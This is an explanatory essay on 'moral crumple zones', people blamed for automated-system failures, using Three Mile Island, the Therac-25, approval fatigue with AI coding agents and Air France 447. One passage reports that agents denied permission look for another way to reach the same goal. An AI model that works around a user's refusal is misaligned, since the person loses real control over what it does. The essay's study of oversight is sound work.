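# Moral crumple zones: when humans answer for decisions that machines shape

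## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who gives her fullest account of it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). It refers to the part of a car that folds in a crash to absorb the force of the impact. Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the moral and legal consequences can fall on the nearest person, whether or not anyone planned it that way. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the human's expense. The people exposed to this are supervising humans, whose job is to watch, approve or take over from a system, such as pilots, test drivers, clinicians and reviewers.

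The idea grew out of research on aircraft. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, studied the history of autopilots and cruise control to see how driverless cars might affect liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty for a harm. They found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of what the humans had done. Elish posted a first draft of *Moral Crumple Zones* in April 2016. Early wording in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* also calls the zones "liability sponges" and describes the human as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The 2019 article drops "intended" and says the component "bears the brunt". This small change suits the argument because the people in Elish's main cases could end up with the blame without anyone having planned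 it.

### Three Mile Island

Her first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to release it. Up to this point, the plant had responded as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

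The operators did not know the valve was open because instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The indicator light tracked the electric power to the valve rather than its position. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, since the vessel was always full in normal operation and nobody had seen a need for one. The operators inferred the water level from the pressurizer, a tank attached to the same circuit. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into that tank, so the reading rose while the core was losing its coolant.

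The operators' next actions turned a fault into a meltdown. They had learned in training to keep the circuit from filling completely, and the pressurizer reading suggested it was about to, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, which had started automatically. Later they switched off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking because they were pumping steam along with water. More than a third of the core melted, although the NRC reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

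The operators did have some clues. The pipe below the stuck valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The crew discounted the reading because a small leak usually kept that pipe hot, and they were dealing with more than a hundred alarms. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to accounts that consider only what happened in the control room. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the sequence and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Workers had been instructed to cut corners when testing valves, which saved the managers money and time. The designers of the control room had left out the readings that the operators most needed.

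Press coverage of the accident emphasized the operators' mistakes. Two weeks afterward, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story opened with operators who had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only in its last lines that control rooms are often badly designed. The presidential commission under John Kemeny described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. The American Institute of Physics emphasized those failures in the headline of its news report, *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Twenty years later, a journalist still said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. Elish observes that "human error" generally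 means the operator's error and not the designer's.

Her evidence here is a few headlines, a commission report and a documentary, with no count of the coverage as a whole. It shows that prominent sources blamed the operators and that the blame lasted, but not how many people came to believe it. The NRC's current account attributes the accident to equipment, design and workers.

### The Therac-25 and the conditions for a crumple zone

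Blame does not always fall on the nearest person. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. An earlier model had independent hardware circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong, but AECL left much of that protection to software in the Therac-25.

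The best-documented overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it, and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the one prescribed. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died of the overdose five months later. In April the same thing happened to a second patient, who died within three weeks.

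She could easily have become a crumple zone, because she had mistyped an entry and carried on past an error message. But the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her to repeat what she had done. According to Leveson and Turner, they eventually found that if an operator edited the prescription fast enough, as anyone does after hundreds of treatments, the software missed part of the change and set up the machine inconsistently. AECL had told the hospital after the first accident that an overdose was impossible, but its engineers now produced the fault on their own machine. On May 2, 1986, the US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective, and in June a *New York Times* headline attributed a patient's death to a "Computer Mistake".

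Elish compares Three Mile Island with the Therac-25 to identify some conditions under which moral crumple zones are likely to form. The first is timing, since they form right after a highly publicised accident, when reporters need a cause and investigators do not yet have one. The Therac-25 story reached the public only after the fault had been traced to the manufacturer. (Elish puts the delay at nearly two years. By Leveson and Turner's dates it was a little over one, but the point still holds.) The second condition is the operator's position. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong and had some means of acting, so observers could imagine them doing better, whereas the Therac-25 operator in Tyler had a console that showed an underdose. The last condition concerns the machine. The Therac-25 failed to do what its makers had designed it to do, so there was a defect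 to blame, whereas Elish holds that the system at Three Mile Island performed as designed and that the design was the problem.

These are hypotheses from a few hand-picked accidents, and the last is shaky. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open, so it was not performing as designed, yet the operators were still blamed. Leveson and Turner's history also suggests a condition missing from Elish's account, that somebody on the operator's side could reproduce the fault. They write that without Hager's persistence, the software problems might have been understood even later.

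### Scapegoats, gaps and the limits of the term

A scapegoat is usually someone others choose to take the blame for them. Elish says a moral crumple zone is more than this, because the structure of a system can put the blame on someone even if no one lies or schemes. If the rules treat an automated system as sound so long as it works within its stated limits, the human is blamed by elimination for any failure at the edge of those limits, as happened to the pilots of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

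A moral crumple zone also differs from a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person is held responsible. The two can occur together. Elish describes operators absorbing responsibility when there are gaps in accountability, so a pilot may in practice be blamed for a harm that looks to philosophers like a responsibility gap.

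The definition mentions legal as well as moral consequences, but her article is about public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She does think that these perceptions influence the law through press accounts and official reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights. She isn't arguing against automation either, and in a note she credits highly automated systems with making air travel significantly safer. That is consistent with the idea of a moral crumple zone, because a machine can reduce accidents and still leave the wrong person blamed for those that remain.

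Later writers have stretched the term. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with robot swarms in emergencies, stays close to Elish and adds that the danger is greatest where the required human approval is a rubber stamp. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) applies the term to regulations that treat an AI agent as though it decided and understood, so that accountability shifts to the software. That is a real worry, but it is nearly the reverse of Elish's, because her metaphor requires a person who takes the blame.

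### What "responsible" means

Saying that blame fell on the wrong person assumes a standard for identifying the right one. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a usable standard, based on distinctions by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A person is causally responsible for a harm if their act or omission helped cause it, even in a minor way. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Moral responsibility means that others can fairly ask a person to justify what happened, and can fairly blame that person if he or she took less care than those others were owed. Legal responsibility means liability under the law.

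Causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues add a control condition and a knowledge condition. The control condition requires that the person had a real option of acting otherwise and could have made a difference to the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what was at stake. They suggest that blame shifts toward the operator because a failure to step in is the most visible cause of an accident and because stepping in was the operator's job. Those facts establish causal responsibility and role responsibility, but they don't show whether the operator met the control and knowledge conditions.

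Of these conditions, the one the operators at Three Mile Island mostly lacked was knowledge, which Elish's phrase "limited control" somewhat obscures. They could have made a difference by leaving the emergency cooling alone. Their lack of knowledge was also a matter of degree, since the hot pipe was a clue that a better-trained crew might have understood. Porter and colleagues allow for such cases, accepting that a supervising human may bear some of the fault without bearing all of it. They use a separate term, "liability sink", for the legal version of the problem, where the nearest human absorbs the liability. Their example is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

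### Advice, approval and watching

How far a supervising human can meet the two conditions depends on how much is automated. Elish cites a scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Most disputes about blame involve systems between these extremes.

An advisory system makes recommendations, but a human formally decides. The standard example is software that suggests a treatment to a doctor, who must act before anything happens to the patient. Other systems act after a person approves. In 2015, Tesla proposed that its cars would change lanes by themselves once the driver had approved the manoeuvre with the turn signal. Still others, such as autopilots, act under supervision and continue unless the person notices a problem and intervenes. People commonly call an arrangement "human in the loop" if a person must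 approve, or can stop, what the system does. The term covers very different arrangements, because a system that needs approval waits if the person is distracted, while one that is only supervised carries on.

By this measure the advisory system looks safest for the patient and fairest to whoever is blamed, because the doctor has to act, can refuse, and has the training to know when to. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) questions this. It describes organisations that put a tool into high-risk work without analysing whether it suits the work, and rely on the professional judgment of staff to make up the difference. If a medical chatbot then recommends a harmful combination of drugs, the nurse who failed to catch it gets the blame. Whether that is fair depends on whether the nurse had the time and information to catch the error, and the power to overrule the chatbot. Without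 these, the nurse has only nominal responsibility, which means being formally answerable for a decision without the means to change it. A nurse who cannot catch the error does not protect the patient either, so having a human formally decide may do less to reduce harm than to supply someone to blame.

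## How a person can hold authority without real control

A nurse who must approve a chatbot's recommendations has the same duty to check them whether the shift leaves ten minutes for each patient or ten seconds. The duty comes from a job description or a regulation, and neither changes when the conditions for carrying it out get worse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what those conditions are. On their account, a person who oversees an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only with all four of the following:

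- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on that action and follow through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. These largely overlap with the control and knowledge conditions, but they also include the person's state of mind, since someone with a working stop button and a clear display may still be unable to concentrate on a dull job. If they are right, a reviewer who cannot work as a safeguard is usually a poor target for blame too. There are exceptions, because someone can know enough to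 share the fault but too little to be a reliable safeguard, as was perhaps true of the operators at Three Mile Island.

A person can seem to have causal power over a system without having it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only appear to influence the system, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the reviewer's decisions by default. In the drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice also felt that they knew less. Perhaps more often, reviewers can refuse but are penalized for it, as when a manager counts only completed cases and each refusal lowers the reviewer's total. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to stop people from reviewing cases in which they would benefit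 from an approval.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of the ways people lose control were known long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the work as they can and leave the rest to the operators. The rest is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

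Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skills decay without use. After months of watching a screen, an experienced operator may correct the process as a novice would, overshooting and making it swing. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people learn this by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The system also tends to hand over control when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

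The operator also needs time to learn what the process is doing. Manual operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly hasn't had that time and must act on very little information. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, and that a plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

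Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. People monitor a system less closely when it usually works, a decline called automation complacency. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

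Even an alert operator may be unable to check the system's decisions. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. At best, the operator can judge whether the result looks acceptable, but that is a weak test if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The operator's information may also come from the system itself. Automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control.

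Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on earlier studies and industrial experience. The problem is less severe where operators deal with alarms all day, because they get plenty of practice. The most reliable systems rarely need an operator, so they may require the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more dependable and that the ironies remained.

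### Approving what an AI agent does

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, often have too many events to deal with, whereas Bainbridge's operators had too few. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reading two hundred requests at thirty seconds each would take an hour and forty minutes, which is longer than most people who delegate work to an agent want to spend on approvals.

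Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably for harmless routine commands. Better evidence that attention fades comes from an Anthropic test described by the website Hyrax, in which people blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with automatic screening, so it had a reason to show manual approval at its worst. But the decline is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes the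 same decline as a hypothesis for later research, and reports that most developers found supervision demanding even when agents reduced their workload.

Hyrax reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Plans may need correcting more often than commands do. People may also exercise judgment when they can assess what they are shown, and they often can't assess individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command text, which people without technical training typically cannot assess. Some prompts request permission for an action without giving any context. Even an expert may learn little from a short command. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

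*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports fall under both). Because these are all reports of trouble, they can't show how often review fails, but they do show that people gave up a control they formally had. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts per session they would otherwise have had to answer.

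*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that when a user denies an agent permission, the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal. This is useful if the user objected only to that step, for instance because it would have exposed private data. But a user who objected to the goal itself has to recognise the next attempt and refuse again.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument directly to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop as well. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, tired reviewers will reward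 confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next review shallower. Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and needs someone to follow a plan while it is running. The distinction is fair, but the evidence for long-term decline is thinner than the evidence that people tire within a session, and some of it comes from tasks such as essay writing.

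### What the person's answer can change

How much a reviewer's answer matters depends on what the software does with it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements between humans and software on this basis. It borrows the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that pauses at certain points, passes a question to an outside source (in this case a human), and continues with the answer. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. A question whose answer the program ignores is not a real query, and the power to halt the program doesn't count as one either.

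If the program makes no real queries to the human, the human can only let it finish or stop it, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. If it makes exactly one, at the end, and the answer becomes the result, they call it an endpoint action. If it makes more than one, and perhaps any number, they call it involved interaction. (The corresponding mathematical terms are a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.) In their example, a route planner might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with the driver, from the departure time to the number of stops.

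By this test, a prompt that offers only "allow" or "stop" is trivial monitoring, however often it appears. So is a prompt that lets the user refuse if the agent then reaches the same result another way. A doctor who sees a recommendation and can choose any treatment is formally performing an endpoint action, but in practice this can become trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues cite a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which a human formally made the final decision but the courts treated the score as if it had decided the outcome.

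Chiodo and colleagues call a person's role "trivial" when the person can only stop the system. The word is unfortunate, because a nurse who can only veto a prescription can still prevent the whole harm, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a system can be a crucial safety role. They also put the safety driver of Uber's test car in this class, although a driver who takes the wheel can steer as well as stop. The driver's more serious problem was too little time, since the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

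The classification describes what a person's answer can change, but it doesn't cover whether the person is able to give a good one. A driver could choose among 1,048,576 routes by answering twenty yes-or-no questions, but no driver could use a list of all the routes. Chiodo and colleagues therefore pair the classification with five places where an arrangement can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They favour involved interaction because each real query gives the person some insight into what the machine is doing. But more questions also tire the person and make it harder to trace a bad result to any one answer. They see an unavoidable trade-off between making a system easier to understand during use and being able to say afterwards who was responsible.

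### Measuring the human's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure how much people's decisions actually change outcomes, rather than how much they could. This causal responsibility can be much smaller than the responsibility that comes with a role. An employer may give someone a duty without the authority to carry it out, which they call a responsibility-authority double bind. Even a person with full authority to overrule a system may make little difference if the system is nearly always better informed.

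Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Where Z is the final outcome and Y is everything the system contributed, the human's share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

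The fraction's denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and its numerator is the average uncertainty that remains once you know what the system measured, concluded and recommended. Douer and Meyer assume that no other source of noise affects the outcome, so they attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human.

Suppose a system recommends "approve" and "deny" equally often, and a human departs from the recommendation at random 5% of the time. The final decisions also split evenly, because departures in the two directions balance out, so their entropy, H(Z), is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. Dividing this by H(Z) gives the human's share, about 0.29. If the human departs only 1% of the time, the share falls to about 0.08.

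The share depends on both the rate of disagreement and how predictable the decisions were to begin with. If the system recommended "approve" 90% of the time, the same 5% of random departures would give a share of about 0.49.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human who decides whether to fire. They assume that the human is rational, knows how accurate the system is, and wants the same results as its designers. The human's share then depends mostly on how well the human and the system can each tell targets from non-targets. In their calculations, the share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the human and the designers weigh the possible errors very differently, the share can rise to 40–50% even with a far superior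 system, because the human has reason to distrust its recommendations.

They also find that a weapon that waits for approval and one that fires unless someone stops it can give the human the same share. This holds only because the model leaves out time, so it doesn't account for how a distracted operator would make the two weapons differ.

### Testing the measure on students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of shorter, intact items or longer, defective ones. The groups overlapped, so length alone could not show which group an item came from. A red or green light showed a system's classification. Half of the students had an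 easy version of the task and half a hard one. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate system (right 87% of the time) and 100 with a weaker one (right 69% of the time).

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two systems, both good at telling the items apart. One weighted errors the same way the students' payoffs did. The other was set so strongly against missing defects that it showed red on 80% of trials. After using each system, the students in both experiments rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale.

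| Task and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: hard task, matching system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: hard task, overcautious system | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

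Across these six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares, and 0.94 between the measured share and felt contribution. These correlations rest on only six averages, and high correlations can hide large errors. With the hard task and the accurate system, students took nearly four times the model's optimal share. They overrated their own ability, and taking the larger share made their results worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light.

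People's sense of their contribution followed their real contribution quite well, although it depended more on how good they thought the system was. But sensing a contribution is not quite the same as feeling responsible. Douer and Meyer asked students whether they had used the system's verdicts and could have managed without them. The only question that used the word "responsible" was about another person in the same position, and its average scores ranged from 4.0 to 5.9. The experiments also could not show much about fading attention, because the researchers kept them short to avoid fatigue.

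### When a careful reviewer scores zero

The measure's main weakness is that it counts every departure from the system's recommendation as a contribution, even one made for no reason. Suppose a system recommends "approve" and "deny" equally often and is wrong in 1% of each. A reviewer who studies every file and corrects exactly those errors has a share of 0.08, the same as someone who reads nothing and departs at random 1% of the time. If the system happens to make no errors, the careful reviewer agrees with it every time and scores zero, as does a colleague who accepts every recommendation unread. Someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1. A low share may therefore mean that the reviewer had no control, or that the reviewer had control and was right not to use it.

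This matters when somebody uses the number to judge blame. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 sensors wrongly reports a full container as empty. Even when the operator suspects a mistake, the container is empty 99.8% of the time. A needless check costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a container with milk in it costs about 5,040. On average, checking a suspicious alert costs about 748 shekels, while flushing without checking costs about 11. The best policy is therefore always to flush, which makes the operator's share of responsibility zero.

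The researchers then described an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought this person bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor held them fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal because they had only five respondents, but they see a risk that managers will blame operators unjustly. That risk is real, but the operator's average contribution of zero does not prove that the blame was unjust here. In the story, the shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask, so the operator still had some control over that batch.

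Douer and Meyer (2023) partly answer this problem in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* with two measures for a single past decision. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person's own observations. The other compares the expected value of the person's choice with that of the best available choice, given everything the person knew. In their example, a system reports a signal, but the person sees strong evidence against one. The combined evidence puts the chance of a signal at only about 8%. The person overrules the system and turns out to be wrong, but the choice still gets the top score for reasonableness. By the same standard, a reviewer who agrees with a system for good reasons also gets the top score.

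But the calculation starts from the information the person had. A nurse who approves a dangerous prescription because the screen shows nothing wrong has also chosen reasonably, and the score does not show that the fault lay with whoever designed the screen.

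## Pilots and automated flight: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots have supervised automatic systems for much longer than nurses or programmers have, and US law is clear about who answers for the result. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the captain is "directly responsible" for how the aircraft is flown and has final authority over it (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency, the captain may also break other flight rules as far as necessary. This authority covers the flight but not the aircraft's design, so the captain cannot change what the autopilot does when a sensor fails.

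Elish and Hwang traced how American courts handled autopilots from the 1950s, when the devices became standard. Some pilots lost their cases because they had not used the autopilot. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulent wake of a jet airliner, and the court blamed the pilot for leaving off an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. Manufacturers did better in court. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), which followed a passenger plane's crash into a mountain, the plaintiffs argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot because the switch had no guard. The court ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that the manual's warning about the switch was itself a kind of guard.

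There were exceptions. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a malfunctioning autopilot made a plane manoeuvre suddenly, injuring a passenger, and a California appeals court required the airline to prove that it could not have prevented the fault. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's manufacturer because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had been on and malfunctioned. Such evidence rarely survives a crash. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now almost never win against autopilot manufacturers.

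These are only a handful of cases, some about small private planes, and they don't show how often each side won. *Nelson* also shows that an airline may pay when nobody thinks the pilot did anything wrong. The pattern is clearer in accident investigations. Elish and Hwang call pilot error "the most convenient explanation for all parties except the pilot". US investigators attributed most airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to crew error, although they acknowledged in a 1994 study that such accidents typically also had other human, mechanical and environmental causes.

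### What certification assumes about the pilot

Regulators must certify an aircraft autopilot before anyone can sell it. The US rules that Elish and Hwang discuss require that a pilot can quickly disengage or overpower it. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aircraft must also remain safe if the pilot, after recognising a malfunction, takes three seconds to act during a climb, cruise or descent, or one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures.

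Elish argues that this arrangement determines in advance who can be at fault. An autopilot that gives the pilot the specified time has worked correctly by its certification standard, whatever happens next. No certificate covers how well the autopilot and the pilot work together, so when they fail together, only the pilot can be found at fault.

The guidance she cites is for small aircraft, and a three-second limit was not the difficulty on Air France 447, where 46 seconds passed between the handover and the start of the continuous stall warning. But a version of her argument applies to airliners. Their manufacturers grade each possible failure by how dangerous it is, and the grade depends partly on how they expect the crew to respond. If the engineers expect pilots to cope, they can grade the failure "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the design then has to meet less demanding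 requirements. The safety calculation therefore includes the pilots' response, even if nobody has checked that pilots respond that way. The failures behind the crashes of Air France 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were both graded "major" for normal flight.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using flight recorders that searchers raised from the Atlantic 23 months after the crash.

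At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while his colleague had 4,479. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his deputy. The investigators thought this co-pilot felt he had all the responsibilities of a relief captain but not all the information he needed, a position close to nominal responsibility.

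The plane measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. At 2:10:05, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The computers could no longer find readings that agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected.

The same disagreement removed the plane's protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. In the A330's "normal law", the computers limit this angle, so the plane cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. After the speed readings became unreliable, the controls switched to "alternate law", which has a stall warning but no such limit.

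The pilot said "I have the controls" and began correcting a roll to the right. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the plane climbed from its cruising height of 35,000 feet. His colleague noticed that they had lost the speed readings and told him several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the plane kept climbing and slowing down. The speed on the left-hand display became correct again after 29 seconds.

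At 2:10:51, a synthetic voice began to repeat "STALL", and the warning continued for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot increased the thrust and kept pulling up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet and then started to fall. The other co-pilot briefly took the controls, but the first took them back almost immediately, and neither announced what he was doing.

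The captain returned at about 2:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped. The plane was still stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and was losing about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning had stopped because of a feature meant to prevent false alarms. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so the computers treated their readings as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, as they were in this deep stall. When the pilot at the controls lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. When he raised it, the warning stopped. At least twice, he responded to the warning by pulling up.

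None of the three pilots said the plane was stalling. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

### What the investigators found and what the press reported

Much of the American coverage emphasized the pilots. Elish gives the example of a 2012 CNN story about the French report. The story began with pilots who did not know how to react and lost "cognitive control of the situation". It mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the probes. Air France had modified its first plane two days before the crash. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 newspaper article on an earlier Airbus, in which an expert promised that the computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

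As with Three Mile Island, her evidence about the press is a few stories rather than a count. The journalists' emphasis on the crew also had a basis in the official investigation. BEA described the accident as a succession of six events. One was the false airspeed readings, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do, from the first nose-up inputs to never recognising the stall. The investigators also wrote the words about losing cognitive control.

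But the investigators also asked why trained pilots had behaved this way, and much of their answer concerned the cockpit and the pilots' training. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the crew got no message about this, only a quick succession of messages about its consequences. On the main display, two green guidance bars disappeared and came back several times, and BEA thought they might have encouraged the pilot to pull up. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack.

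All three pilots had practised dealing with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the co-pilots had never trained for it, or for flying by hand, at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the warning was coming. In earlier incidents, other crews had also failed to apply the airspeed procedure and had treated stall warnings as false alarms. The BEA's investigators concluded that another crew might well ignore the first brief warnings as this one had.

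This is good evidence that the training was at fault, because a mistake that many crews make is hard to blame on one of them. But the training doesn't fully explain the crash, because the crews in those earlier incidents had also skipped the procedure and their planes had stayed close to their flight paths. The Air France pilots also climbed into a stall, in turbulence at night, with misleading instruments.

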